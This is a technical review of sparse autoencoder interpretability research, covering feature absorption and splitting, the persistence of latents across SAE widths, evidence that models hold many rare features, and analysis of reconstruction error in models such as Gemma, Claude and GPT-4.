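At a width of 2,048, the latents showed the pattern that absorption predicts. The general "a" latent missed 61% to 76% of the words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as". A separate latent for each of these beginnings fired on 78% to 89% of those words, and its direction contained a sizeable part of the general "a" direction.

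In the widest SAE, the general latent fired on nearly all the words again, even though the specific latents remained. The specific latents also stopped sharing a direction. The median cosine between latents for words beginning with "a" fell from 0.14 at a width of 32,768 to 0.01 at 131,072.

The widest SAE could also use four times as many active latents, so width alone may not explain the recovery. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active latents at every width, the general latent no longer disappeared at intermediate widths. This makes sense because a TopK SAE has no penalty on strength, so absorption helps it only when active latents are scarce. An L1 penalty favors absorption at any width, because one latent at strength 1.41 always incurs a smaller penalty than two at strength 1.

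### Atoms and molecules

Peng and colleagues built a theory around results like these. It starts from the discrete reading, in which every activation vector is a sum of at most K features from a much longer list of M. Each feature, which they call an atom, has a fixed direction and a strength that can't be negative. They also assume that no combination of up to 2K atoms comes close to cancelling out, which ensures the strengths can be worked out from the vector.

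Their uniqueness theorem also assumes that every group of K atoms occurs together at widely varying strengths. Any other list that describes all the vectors exactly must then use at least K entries at a time. If it has fewer than M entries, it must sometimes use at least 2K. With eight atoms per input, for example, a list even one entry shorter than M needs at least 16 entries for some inputs.

Latents for combinations of features can't reconstruct these inputs better than latents for individual features, because the features vary in strength. A "red-and-green" latent that reconstructs inputs with equal amounts of both colours can't reconstruct one with twice as much red as green. The view that latents represent combinations is therefore most plausible for features that are either present or absent, such as a particular word in a particular subject.

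The theorem assumes discrete features and does not show that models have them, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. Its assumption about cancellation already rules out the four-latent solution for a circle, because "up" and "down" at equal strength cancel exactly.

Real SAEs have fewer latents than the model has features, so the theory's main result concerns SAEs that are too narrow. Let T(m) be the summed frequencies of all the atoms except the m most common. An SAE with m latents whose error is close to the lowest possible will recover every atom whose frequency is at least

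C × T(m),

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. Peng and colleagues call this the recovery principle. It requires the SAE to allow exactly K active latents. It also requires any two atoms to occur apart often enough, because nothing could separate two atoms that always appeared together.

The guarantee is weak, because if frequencies fall as in the allocation model with α = 0.7, an SAE a hundred times wider is guaranteed to recover only about seven times as many atoms. But it does imply that once an atom is common enough to be recovered, every wider SAE will recover it too.

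Latents that do not match an atom are molecules, whose directions mix several atoms. Suppose a model has atoms for pets, cats and dogs, and every text about a cat or a dog also activates the pet atom. If the SAE has only one latent for these three atoms, it learns a molecule that is mostly "pet" and fires on both animals. With two latents, it learns "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", and no latent fires on pets in general. With three, it can learn each atom separately, so one latent again fires on pets in general.

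The last step also needs two active latents, one for "pet" and one for the animal. If the SAE can activate only one at a time, its latents stay split however wide it becomes. According to the theory, then, SAEs that are too narrow or too sparse learn combinations of features, while other SAEs learn the discrete features themselves. In Bricken and colleagues' version of the discrete reading, splitting brings an SAE steadily closer to the real features. In this theory, a broad latent can temporarily disappear as the SAE widens, even though its feature exists.

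A latent in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the robots of the Transformers films. Peng and colleagues needed a sum of 17 latents from the widest SAE, which has separate latents for these subjects, to match its direction closely. This shows that the original latent was a mixture, but it doesn't show that the latents in the widest SAE are atoms. Peng and colleagues use them as stand-ins for atoms, and an SAE ten times wider might split them too.

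### Simulations with flat and hierarchical features

Peng and colleagues tested the recovery principle on artificial 512-dimensional vectors, each containing exactly eight atoms. The flat version had 4,096 atoms with no family structure. The hierarchical version had 1,024 families, each with a parent and two children, and each of its vectors contained four parents and one child of each. They trained TopK SAEs with widths from 128 up to the number of atoms, and varied both the number of active latents and how fast the atoms' frequencies fell.

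A latent counts as persistent if it has a one-to-one match in every wider SAE of the series. The comparison was based on when latents fired and how strongly, with eight active latents and one intermediate setting for the frequencies. By this measure, 94% to 96% of latents persisted on the flat data and 92% to 99% on the hierarchical data.

Decoder directions were less stable in the hierarchical case. Only 62% persisted from the SAE with 128 latents, compared with 92% from the one with 2,048. Allowing far too few active latents harmed activity-based matches most.

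These results look much better than Plascencia's, where no SAE recovered all the features. Both experiments had about eight features present at once, but Plascencia's used 64 dimensions instead of 512. It is unclear which setup is closer to a language model, so high persistence on sparse artificial data is only a partial guide. The simulations also contain no manifolds, so they do not show how persistent latents would be for continuous features.

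### Latents that survive in wider SAEs

In the embedding models, Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7. About 73% of the latents in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents persisted in all five wider SAEs, compared with 69% for Nemotron. When they compared activity instead of direction, the figures were 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

Retraining an SAE with a different random seed gives a useful baseline, because a latent that does not reappear at the same width is unlikely to persist at larger widths. These are the results for directions in the Gemini model.

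| Width | Matched in another SAE of the same width | Matched in every wider SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% |

In the narrowest SAE, nearly all the latents reappear in a second training run with a different seed, but about two fifths have no match in at least one wider SAE, so width itself must be changing these latents. At a width of 32,768, latents have matches in every wider SAE almost as often as they reappear in a second run, so most of the unmatched ones are probably unstable for reasons unrelated to width. The comparison between the two widths is somewhat uneven, because latents at 32,768 need matches in only two wider SAEs instead of eight.

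SAEs trained on different data learn many similar latents. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on several collections of text, and between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of collections. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the share was at most 15% and typically about 1%. Latents that fired often were more likely to match, as the recovery principle predicts.

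More than half of the latents in an SAE of width 4,096 still have counterparts with similar activity in an SAE 32 times wider. This is good evidence against the idea that every latent keeps splitting as an SAE grows, because a broad latent that had only been split into smaller pieces would no longer have such a counterpart.

But persistence mostly concerns the latents of narrow SAEs. The 2,974 persistent directions from the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents equal about 2% of the widest SAE's latent count, and the 15,881 from the SAE with 32,768 latents equal 12%. A wide SAE could keep all of these directions and still use most of its remaining latents for tiles or combinations.

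Some of the additional latents match known categories. Peng and colleagues tested latents against word beginnings, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. At every level of these hierarchies, the best single latent was most accurate, on average, at one of the two largest widths. The widest Gemini SAE also has more than 100,000 pairs in which one latent usually fires when a narrower one does, such as "potatoes" and "hash browns". These pairs show that general and specific latents can coexist, but they don't show what the specific latents represent inside the model.

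The number of active latents is still a problem for the theory. Under the theory, the right value should be K at every width, and allowing 128 prevented the general "a" latent from disappearing. But using 128 in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents lowered persistence from 73% to 59%. Either the right value lies in between, or narrow SAEs need a different value from wide ones, a case the theorem does not cover.

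Embedding models also differ from the language models in most SAE research because they summarise a whole text in one vector, whereas a language model has a vector for each token and uses it to predict the next token. Peng and colleagues regard tests on language models' internal activations as the natural next step.

### What counts as the same latent

All these counts depend on the definition of a match. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three definitions: similar decoder directions, similar activity across inputs, and similar effects on the model's output. They prove that two latents can have the same decoder direction but never fire together, or always fire together but have perpendicular decoder directions.

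If one latent splits into n latents with the same direction, each firing on an equal share of the original inputs, then every child matches the original perfectly in direction, but its similarity to the original in activity is 1/√n. This is 0.71 for two children, 0.58 for three and 0.38 for seven. With a threshold of 0.7, a latent that has split into seven would therefore persist by direction but not by activity.

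A threshold of 0.7 also makes some manifolds look like stable features. Suppose two SAEs each cover a circle with four evenly spaced latents, but at different rotations. Every latent in one SAE is within 45 degrees of a latent in the other, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.707. All four would count as matches, even though both sets of directions are arbitrary. For both reasons, the activity-based figures of 60% and 66% are better evidence of persistence than the higher direction-based figures.

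Comparing latents by direction doesn't always find more matches than comparing them by activity, though. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs on a tiny language model, using the same data but different seeds. About 1% of latents had a match of at least 0.7 in another SAE when compared by direction, versus 29% to 31% when compared by activity, depending on the topic of the texts. These SAEs had just 64 latents for 64 dimensions, with a quarter of them active at a time, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger SAEs.

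Any yes-or-no count also hides partial matches. Suvorikova and colleagues instead divide each latent's activity among the latents of the other SAE so that the total mismatch is small. In one example, two latents respond to words such as "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost 99% of the first latent's activity is assigned to the second, but this accounts for only 55% of the second's activity, so the first is roughly a part of the second.

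Two latents with nearly the same direction can still affect the model's output differently. If later layers ignore the part that the directions share and respond only to the small difference, the effects can be opposite. This supports the argument by Bricken and colleagues that small differences within a split family, such as the base64 latents, can carry real information. It also means that the counts based on direction or activity cannot show whether the model treats two latents alike.

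### Few near-duplicates, and what they rule out

Michaud and colleagues found few latents with near-duplicate directions in the Gemma Scope SAEs, and in the one they examined closely, the near-duplicates never fired. In their SAE for InceptionV1, which had 7,680 latents, a much larger share of latents had close neighbours.

The difference in sparsity penalties may explain this contrast. The InceptionV1 SAE used an L1 penalty, which is the same whether one latent fires at strength 1 or two identical latents each fire at strength 0.5, so duplicates can survive. The Gemma Scope SAEs penalise the number of active latents, so two identical latents receive twice the penalty of one, and training tends to silence one of them. We can't conclude from the comparison that image models have more manifolds than language models.

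However, the penalty on the number of active latents would not remove a fine tiling, because when tiles cover separate stretches of a curve, each point activates only one latent. The scarcity of near-duplicates among Gemma Scope's live latents is therefore still evidence against very fine tiling of simple curves.

It is much weaker evidence against manifolds in general. Bhalla and colleagues argue that similar directions are not enough to identify the latents that belong to one manifold. They were criticising Engels and colleagues' method of grouping latents by direction, but the point also applies here. A test for near-duplicates can miss latents that span a circle. Four such latents are perpendicular or opposite to each other, and seven spaced evenly around the circle have a cosine similarity of 0.62 with their neighbours, far below the 0.97 that Michaud and colleagues looked for.

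Many latents in wide SAEs don't reappear when training starts from a different seed. Two SAEs might cover the same manifold with different latents, or each might learn a different selection from a large number of rare features. Suvorikova and colleagues found a clue in three larger models, including GPT-2, by ranking latents by energy (average squared activity). The weakest latents, which together had about 10% of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40% of the mismatch between seeds. The strongest, with half of the energy, accounted for only 16% to 29%.

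Rare features would produce this pattern, but fine tiles might too, since each tile fires on only a small part of a manifold. We could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether a few latents from the other SAE span the directions of the unmatched latents. They should if the unmatched latents are tiles, but not if they represent different rare features.

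## Evidence that models hold very many rare, specific features

Language models learn many obscure facts, which is the main reason to expect rare features among the latents that don't reappear between SAEs. Chris Olah's example of San Francisco, in Anthropic's July 2024 updates, gives a sense of how many features SAEs miss. Claude had learned about the city's coffee shops, and even which streets cross, but the SAE with 13 million latents had found features for only some of the neighbourhoods. Olah supposed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. If each has its own feature, the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found, or more than a billion.

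The estimate is rough, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the updates like remarks at a lab meeting. The estimate also extrapolates from one city to everything the model represents, though a subject such as punctuation may not contain details as specific as a city's coffee shops. Olah makes a similar argument about people, noting that Claude had information about him but the SAE was a long way from having a latent for him.

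Two months earlier, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had measured part of this gap in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The narrowest had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two and the widest had eleven. The two wider SAEs also had a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the narrowest, much like Leask and colleagues' novel latents. Claude could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, yet the widest SAE had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

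Many of the country latents fire on descriptions of a country as well as on its name, so they detect more than a particular word.

### How common a concept must be to get a latent

Templeton and colleagues then tested which concepts have a latent. They chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). For each concept, they gave Claude a prompt naming it and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether the description was specific to the concept.

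The more often a concept appeared, the more likely it was to have a latent. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having one was similar in all four categories. In each SAE, this frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The widest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so a concept had to appear roughly once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live latents, which is close to Olah's estimate.

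This is good evidence that wider SAEs keep finding rarer concepts, but it doesn't show that most new latents represent them. Suppose all features are discrete and the nth most common is about 1/n as common as the first (Zipf's law). An SAE a hundred times wider would then lower the threshold a hundredfold and find a hundred times as many features. In the pathological regime of the allocation model, the threshold could fall by a similar factor, but the SAE would find far fewer new features because most of the extra latents would tile manifolds.

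Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether the frequency that matters is in Claude's training text or the SAE's, because the two were very similar. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, changed only the SAE's text. They took an SAE with 16,384 latents for Google's Gemma-2b and trained it further on 13.9 million tokens of web text chosen for their similarity to physics papers. They trained another copy on general web text. They counted a token from a set of physics papers as covered if it was among the ten next tokens that any one latent promoted most. The physics SAE covered many more of the rare tokens.

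Both SAEs had the same width and were trained on the same model, so the general SAE had probably failed to capture things that the model already represented. The measure is imprecise, though, because a latent can promote a rare physics term without being specific to one concept.

SAEs also learn rare features more slowly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that, for an isolated feature, the average update to a latent's direction is proportional to how often the feature occurs. With the same starting error, a feature a thousand times rarer gets average updates a thousand times smaller, even if the SAE has a spare latent. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about eight times in the 8 billion vectors that Bricken and colleagues used. An SAE can therefore lack a latent for a rare feature because it was trained too little,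 even if it is wide enough.

The problem also occurs in image models. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an SAE trained on bird photographs had no latent for purple underparts, which very few of the photographs show.

Peng and colleagues found more recent evidence in embedding models. As the SAEs widened, the number of latents for common features stayed about the same, while the number for rare ones grew. A wider SAE keeps broad latents, such as one for music, alongside narrow ones, such as one for John Coltrane. By contrast, when Peng and colleagues added clusters to k-means, which assigns every vector to exactly one cluster, all the clusters became smaller. We would expect latents to shrink in the same way if a wider SAE only divided the same space more finely, so the result fits the discrete reading better than endless subdivision.

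### Common words in particular contexts

The most common words also have many specific latents. Bricken and colleagues, who call these token-in-context features, found a hundred or more for "the". Some token-in-context features are easy to explain, since "die" is an article in German and a verb in English. It is less obvious why a model would distinguish "the" in physics from "the" in mathematics when it could represent the word and the subject separately.

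The narrowest SAE had many latents that fired on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" that begins a word. These at first looked like faults, because a feature for the token alone would waste the layer's neurons. The model can learn which tokens tend to follow "P" without using them. In wider SAEs, Bricken and colleagues found many latents for "P" in different contexts, each with its own effect on the model's predictions. In this case the broad latent looks like the artefact, and the narrow ones better explain what the layer does.

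They also fitted an SAE to a copy of the model with shuffled weights. They found many latents for single tokens in this SAE too, but could make little sense of the rest. The statistics of the text alone therefore don't seem enough to produce meaningful latents for words in context.

They mainly argue that predictions would be less sharp if the contributions of "the" and physics to a token's score (its logit) just added up. Adding 1 to a token's score multiplies its odds by about 2.7. The scores in this table are invented.

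| Current word and subject | Score that "Lagrangian" needs | Score from adding "the" and physics | Score with a feature for "the" in physics as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another word, another subject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "the", another subject | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Another word, physics | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "the", physics | 6 | 3 | 6 |

In a physics text, "Lagrangian" is plausible after "the" but unlikely after most other words. Adding separate contributions from "the" and from the physics context gives "Lagrangian" a score of 3 when the score should be 6, which makes its odds about 20 times too low. Larger contributions would fix this, but they would make "Lagrangian" too likely after "the" in a recipe or after "of" in physics. Whatever starting score and contributions the model uses, at least one of the four scores (after "the" or "of", in physics or a recipe) will be wrong by 0.75 or more. A feature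 for "the" in physics can add the missing 3.

So something in the layer has to respond to the combination, but a short rule might still describe all the combinations. The mathematical "the" latent also fires on words like "special" and "this", which also come before noun phrases. A model could have one list of likely nouns for each subject and promote that list after any word that introduces a noun. It would then need only ten lists to cover the 100 combinations of ten such words and ten subjects.

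The argument is also weaker for deeper models. A one-layer model has no later layer that could combine "the" with physics, but a deeper model does, so the features in a middle layer might still be separate.

### Memorised phrases

In their wider SAEs, Bricken and colleagues also found latents that seem to store exact wording. One series covers part of the warranty disclaimer in many software licences, "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE". Each latent fires at one point in the phrase and promotes the next token, which activates the next latent. They are nearly all-or-nothing and respond to a very specific situation, even though the layer has only 512 neurons. Olah suggested that models may have a great many such memorisation features, most of them too rare for an SAE to find.

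Features like this fit the discrete interpretation because a value halfway between two steps of a legal phrase has no meaning, and knowing one memorised phrase doesn't help predict another.

But a wide SAE could produce such latents even if the model had no separate feature for each step. The phrase usually appears in the same context, so the activation vector at each step is nearly identical every time. A wide SAE can lower its loss by using a separate latent to reconstruct each of these vectors. Such a latent would also promote the right next token, because the vector it reconstructs does.

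### From knowing a fact to having a feature for it

The coffee-shop estimate assumes that a model has a separate feature for each shop it knows. Templeton and colleagues point out that the reconstruction can contain information about a concept even when no latent is dedicated to it. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A modest number of shared features can identify many things this way, since there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five features from 1,000, far more than there are coffee shops.

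But the model can't work out a shop's street just by identifying the shop, so it must store the street somewhere. It could do this in the weights, the fixed numbers that turn one layer's activations into the next layer's. The weights could map features for the words in the shop's name to a feature for the street. In that case, no layer would have a direction that represents this particular shop.

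*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* mentions theory and experiments suggesting that the number of facts a model can store in its weights grows roughly as the square of the number of dimensions in its activation vectors. Its guess for Claude 3 Sonnet is about 8,200 dimensions, which would give 67 million facts, multiplied by an unknown constant. This is too vague to test Olah's estimate, but it suggests that a model can know far more facts than its activation vectors have dimensions.

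If the weights hold the facts, breaking down the weights might produce less splitting than breaking down the activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compared the two approaches at several sizes. For activations it used transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. Latents in a smaller transcoder often had more than one close match in a larger one, a sign of splitting, and this was less common for weight components. However, weight components also bore little resemblance to those found at other sizes, so they may have had fewer multiple matches because they had fewer matches overall, not because they split less.

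One kind of geographical fact can involve thousands of latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used three SAEs with about 65,000 latents each, all for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. They looked for the smallest set of latents that could, for instance, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the city's other attributes, such as its language or continent. The three sets had 12,900, 2,828 and 3,654 latents.

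Between 40% and 59% of the latents in each set were active in fewer than eight of the sampled contexts. We would expect this if many of them were specific to one or a few cities. This could also happen if information about countries were spread thinly over many latents, none of which represented a particular city.

### Testing for distinct effects

A latent for a coffee shop doesn't necessarily match a dedicated feature, even if removing it leaves the model unable to name that shop's street but still able to name the streets of other shops. Removing a latent can only affect texts on which it fires, so a latent for a combination of shared features would give the same result if it fired only on that shop.

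A better test would be to rebuild the activation vector from shared features alone, such as San Francisco, coffee and the words in the shop's name. If the model still gives the right street, it doesn't need a dedicated feature at that layer. If it gives the right street only when we add back the part of the latent's direction that the shared features can't reconstruct, that part carries information specific to the shop. Repeating this for 50 shops would show whether each has its own specific part. If so, swapping these parts between shops should swap the streets the model gives.

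When the later layers act as a fixed linear map, the causal similarity between two latents, as defined by Suvorikova and colleagues, is the product of two numbers, one measuring how similarly the latents fire and the other comparing their directions after the later layers have transformed them. Two latents that never fire together therefore score zero, even if they change the output in exactly the same way. Latents that tile a circle without overlapping would all seem to have unrelated effects by this measure. To find out whether the latents in a split family have distinct effects, we need to compare their transformed directions separately from how they fire.

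Experiments so far show that many latents have specific effects, but not that closely related latents have different effects. Liu and Deng (2026) looked for latents whose directions promote a coherent group of tokens, such as variants of "trust", in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* About a quarter of the latents in their Gemma 2 SAEs qualified. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they removed 100 such latents per layer, each on the text where it fired most strongly. The score of the token most associated with the latent typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for control latents of matched strength. But the controls were latents without a coherent group of tokens, not close relatives of the tested latents, so several near-identical latents for "trust" could all pass this test.

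Removing a latent can also understate its effect. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) points out that when splitting produces two latents with similar directions, removing one leaves the concept partly represented.

The effect of removing a latent also depends on the context. Hoang and colleagues found that removing the same latent in different texts rarely changed the scores in one consistent direction. For latents involved in factual recall, the changes more often stayed within a few directions. A latent for a coffee shop might reasonably affect different tokens when the question is about the shop's owner rather than its street, so a fair comparison would ask the same question about every shop.

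### Why independent facts resist compression

Suppose a model stores the street, owner and opening year of 1,000 coffee shops. If there are 1,024 possible streets, 1,024 possible owners and 32 possible years, each shop takes 10 + 10 + 5 = 25 bits to specify, and the whole table takes 25,000. If the facts are independent, hardly any table has a much shorter description. There are 2^25,000 possible tables but fewer than 2^24,990 descriptions more than ten bits shorter than 25,000 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by that much.

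Latents' directions can be described more briefly when they share a subspace, but the table still takes 25,000 bits. If the subspace has ten dimensions, the coordinates could store the table, because ten coordinates with eight distinguishable values each can hold 30 bits per shop.

Real facts are less independent than this, and directions carry some information about their subjects. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio near the Golden Gate Bridge latent, and latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further away. But you couldn't infer who owns a particular coffee shop from positions like these.

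The table is just as hard to compress if the model stores it in the weights, so the counting argument supports the discrete reading only if the facts have dedicated features. Otherwise, the model could have few features and very many facts connecting them.

The size of the model also limits how independent a billion features can be. Suppose Claude 3 Sonnet has about 70 billion parameters, which is roughly the guess in the comment on Templeton and colleagues. Olah's estimate of 1.3 billion features would then leave about 54 parameters per feature, even if the model used its parameters for nothing else. That is plenty to store a few independent facts, but an arbitrary direction in 8,200 dimensions takes 8,200 numbers to specify. Most of the directions would therefore have to be computed from something shorter, such as the words in each shop's name.

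## What the reconstruction error contains

As an SAE grows and learns more features, the unexplained error should shrink, and how it shrinks gives some evidence about what remains. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths on GPT-4, the widest with 16 million latents, and found that the error levelled off above zero, which they had not expected.

In the fitted formula, the error that remains however wide the SAE is has a floor of exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k) of the variance, where k is the number of active latents. This floor is about 19% for k = 64. With 16 million latents, the formula predicts another 7% that a wider SAE could still remove. Halving this 7% would take about 600 million latents and would reduce the total error only from 26% to 22%. Allowing more active latents lowers the floor slowly, from 21% at k = 16 to 18% at k = 128.

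Errors of this size make the model worse at predicting text. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activation vectors with reconstructions from the widest SAE, GPT-4 performed only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's training computation.

Gao and colleagues suspect that a component of the activations with little structure, perhaps pure noise, causes the floor. They trained SAEs on random noise in 768 dimensions, and the error fell as N^(−0.04), compared with about N^(−0.26) for activations from GPT-2 small. At those rates, a thousandfold increase in width removes 24% of the error on noise and 83% of the error on GPT-2. Over the widths researchers can test, a decline as slow as the one on noise looks nearly constant, so the fitted floor may not be a true limit. Shi and colleagues consider the floor's origin unresolved.

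### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues studied the error vectors of 329 SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope (a similar public collection for Llama 3.1 8B), using about 247,000 activation vectors from 300 texts. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text, which are easier to reconstruct.

For each SAE, they looked for the matrix B that best predicts the error e = x − x̂ from the original vector x, and so makes the average of ‖e − Bx‖² as small as possible. They fitted B, along with a constant offset, on 150,000 of the vectors and tested it on the other 97,000. This splits the error into two parts:

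e = Bx + r

Here Bx is the linear error and r is the nonlinear error. The nonlinear FVU is the average of ‖r‖² divided by the total variance of the activations.

Missing features can produce linear error. If their directions are at right angles to those of every feature that has a latent, a projection recovers exactly what the SAE left out. Interference in the encoder can produce nonlinear error, as in the example with three colours, where the simplest SAE made errors only when colours occurred together. A linear map that returns zero for red and zero for green also returns zero for their sum, so it misses this error. Adding a constant offset doesn't help, because the error is also zero when no colour is present.

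Engels and colleagues could predict between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors this way. The share was smaller for wider SAEs. They could also predict 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared length of the error from a single direction in activation space. Beyond the first few layers, this worked much better than predicting the length from the token's identity, the size of the activation vector or the model's loss on the token.

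Shrinkage can explain at most part of the linear error. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% too short, but if B only corrected for this, its predictions would point in almost the same direction as x. Their cosine similarity with x was about 0.5.

### Which part shrinks with width

In a middle layer of each Gemma 2 model, the linear error fell as the SAEs grew, while the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant for SAEs with similar L0. In the four other layers that Engels and colleagues examined this way, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat with width, but there were few SAEs to compare in those layers. The nonlinear FVU also fell when more latents were active.

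The same tokens were hard to reconstruct at every SAE width. Engels and colleagues predicted a large SAE's error on each token fairly well by multiplying a smaller SAE's error on that token by a fixed number. In a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank as width increased on individual tokens too, while the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same.

The shrinking part fits missing features well. Suppose the error is a sum of missing features at right angles, each with a fixed strength when present. Its squared length is then the sum of their squared strengths. Multiplying each missing direction by its strength and adding the results gives a vector whose dot product with x equals this sum, so x would predict the error's length perfectly. But the prediction would also work reasonably well for any other kind of error that is larger in, say, computer code than in prose, if the model has a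 direction for code. High predictability alone is therefore weak evidence for missing features.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter* used the Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on general text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applies the same regression to SAEs trained on clinical text, also for Gemma 2 9B. These SAEs left a smaller error than Gemma Scope, and a linear map could predict less of it. The remaining error was mostly nonlinear, so specialised training reduced the linear part much more than the nonlinear part. We would expect this if the linear error contains features that are too rare in general text for Gemma Scope to learn.

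### Do the two parts differ in kind?

Engels and colleagues took a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large, and trained a new SAE on each error. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 59%. They also asked a language model to describe 1,000 latents from each new SAE and predict where those latents would fire. Its predictions were about five percentage points more accurate for the SAE trained on linear error.

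Both differences point towards more unlearned features in the linear part, but they are small. The nonlinear error isn't just noise spread evenly over all directions. An SAE with 16,000 latents and 60 active at a time could reconstruct only about 15% of such noise in the model's 3,584 dimensions, far less than the 41% in this test. Noise concentrated in fewer directions would be easier to reconstruct, so the result doesn't rule out noise of that kind.

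The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of that part, though the linear part may have helped slightly more for its size.

### Missing features can cause nonlinear error too

The nonlinear error measures how far the SAE's output departs from a linear function of its input. The error is x − x̂, and a linear map can reproduce x exactly, so any part of the error that a linear map can't predict must come from x̂. The regression therefore can't show that activations themselves contain a linear and a nonlinear part, despite the names of the two error terms.

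Superposition makes such a departure unavoidable even for a very good SAE. In the earlier example, one number stores two rare features, with +1 for A and −1 for B. If the SAE has a latent only for A, its error is 0 when A is present and −1 when B is. The best linear prediction of this error is about half of x, which accounts for only half of the error's variance. The other half counts as nonlinear, although the SAE lacks only a latent for B.

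We can extend this to many features. Suppose an SAE perfectly reconstructs the features it has latents for, which account for a share s of the variance, and that known and missing features are spread evenly over all directions. The best linear guess at the known part is then sx, and the nonlinear FVU is

s(1 − s).

If s is 0.7, the total error is 0.30, of which 0.21 is nonlinear. If s rises to 0.8, the total falls to 0.20 and the nonlinear part to 0.16. So missing features alone can produce a large nonlinear error that shrinks more slowly than the total.

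Engels and colleagues ran into this problem with artificial data. They added up about 100 directions at a time from a list of 100,000 random ones, and hid some of them to imitate an SAE with missing features. They expected the nonlinear error to stay at zero, but it rose and then fell as they hid more features, in line with the formula s(1 − s).

The method worked much better on more realistic data. Engels and colleagues took reconstructions from a Gemma Scope SAE, passed them through the same SAE again, hid some of its latents and added noise. Their estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise they added to the activations, and their estimate of the SAE's own mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the noise they added to its output. The interpretation of the two parts therefore depends on whether the missing features are arranged like the ones the SAE has found. If millions of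 rare features are packed more tightly, some of the nonlinear error comes from them.

### What could keep the error constant

Engels and colleagues describe the reconstruction error as a sum of missing features, a dense component that no small set of directions can capture, and mistakes the SAE introduces. They suspect these mistakes make up most of the nonlinear error.

| Possible source | Kind of error | As width grows |
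|---|---|---|
| Features without a latent | Linear if their directions are separate, otherwise partly nonlinear | Falls |
| Dense features or noise in separate directions | Linear | Stays nearly constant |
| Coarse tiling of a curve | Almost entirely nonlinear | Falls quickly |
| Coarse tiling of a manifold with many dimensions | Mostly nonlinear | Falls slowly |
| Too few active latents | Partly nonlinear | Stays nearly constant |
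| Mistakes by the encoder | Mostly nonlinear | Unclear |

Tiling can produce nonlinear error: if eight latents tile a circle and one fires at each point, a linear map can predict only about 5% of the error. But this error should shrink as the tiles get smaller. The Gemma Scope SAEs for these middle layers range from about 16,000 latents to a million, a factor of 64. If the number of latents on a curve grew by that factor, the error would fall about 4,000-fold. Even on a manifold with eight coordinates, it would fall by about 65%. A constant nonlinear error therefore doesn't look like the result of ever finer tiling. It could still come from manifolds if the larger SAEs add hardly any latents to them, but Engels and colleagues did not test whether manifolds were responsible.

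A limit on active latents would explain more of the pattern. Suppose 100 features are present on a token and the SAE activates only 60 latents. Even if every feature has its own latent, the SAE must leave out about 40 features. Widening the SAE doesn't change this unless it learns latents for combinations of features. Whether it leaves out a given feature depends on the strengths of all the others, so a linear map can't fully predict the error. Allowing more active latents (a higher L0) would reduce the error, as Engels and colleagues observed. Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a text are harder to reconstruct, and suggest that more features are present there.

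The encoder seems to matter less. Engels and colleagues replaced it with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that searches for a good combination of latents on each token, and kept the decoder and the number of active latents the same. The total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear FVU hardly changed. They think the search mostly corrected easy errors such as shrinkage. Since gradient pursuit chooses latents greedily and can't change their directions, this result doesn't show that the dictionary is as good as possible.

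Engels and colleagues also suggest that part of the error may consist of nonlinear functions of the model's features, which SAEs might never learn. An example would be a component whose strength is the product of two other features' strengths. But if this component has its own direction, a linear map can read it from the activation vector, so it would appear in the linear error. Nonlinear error is therefore poor evidence that the model computes something nonlinear.

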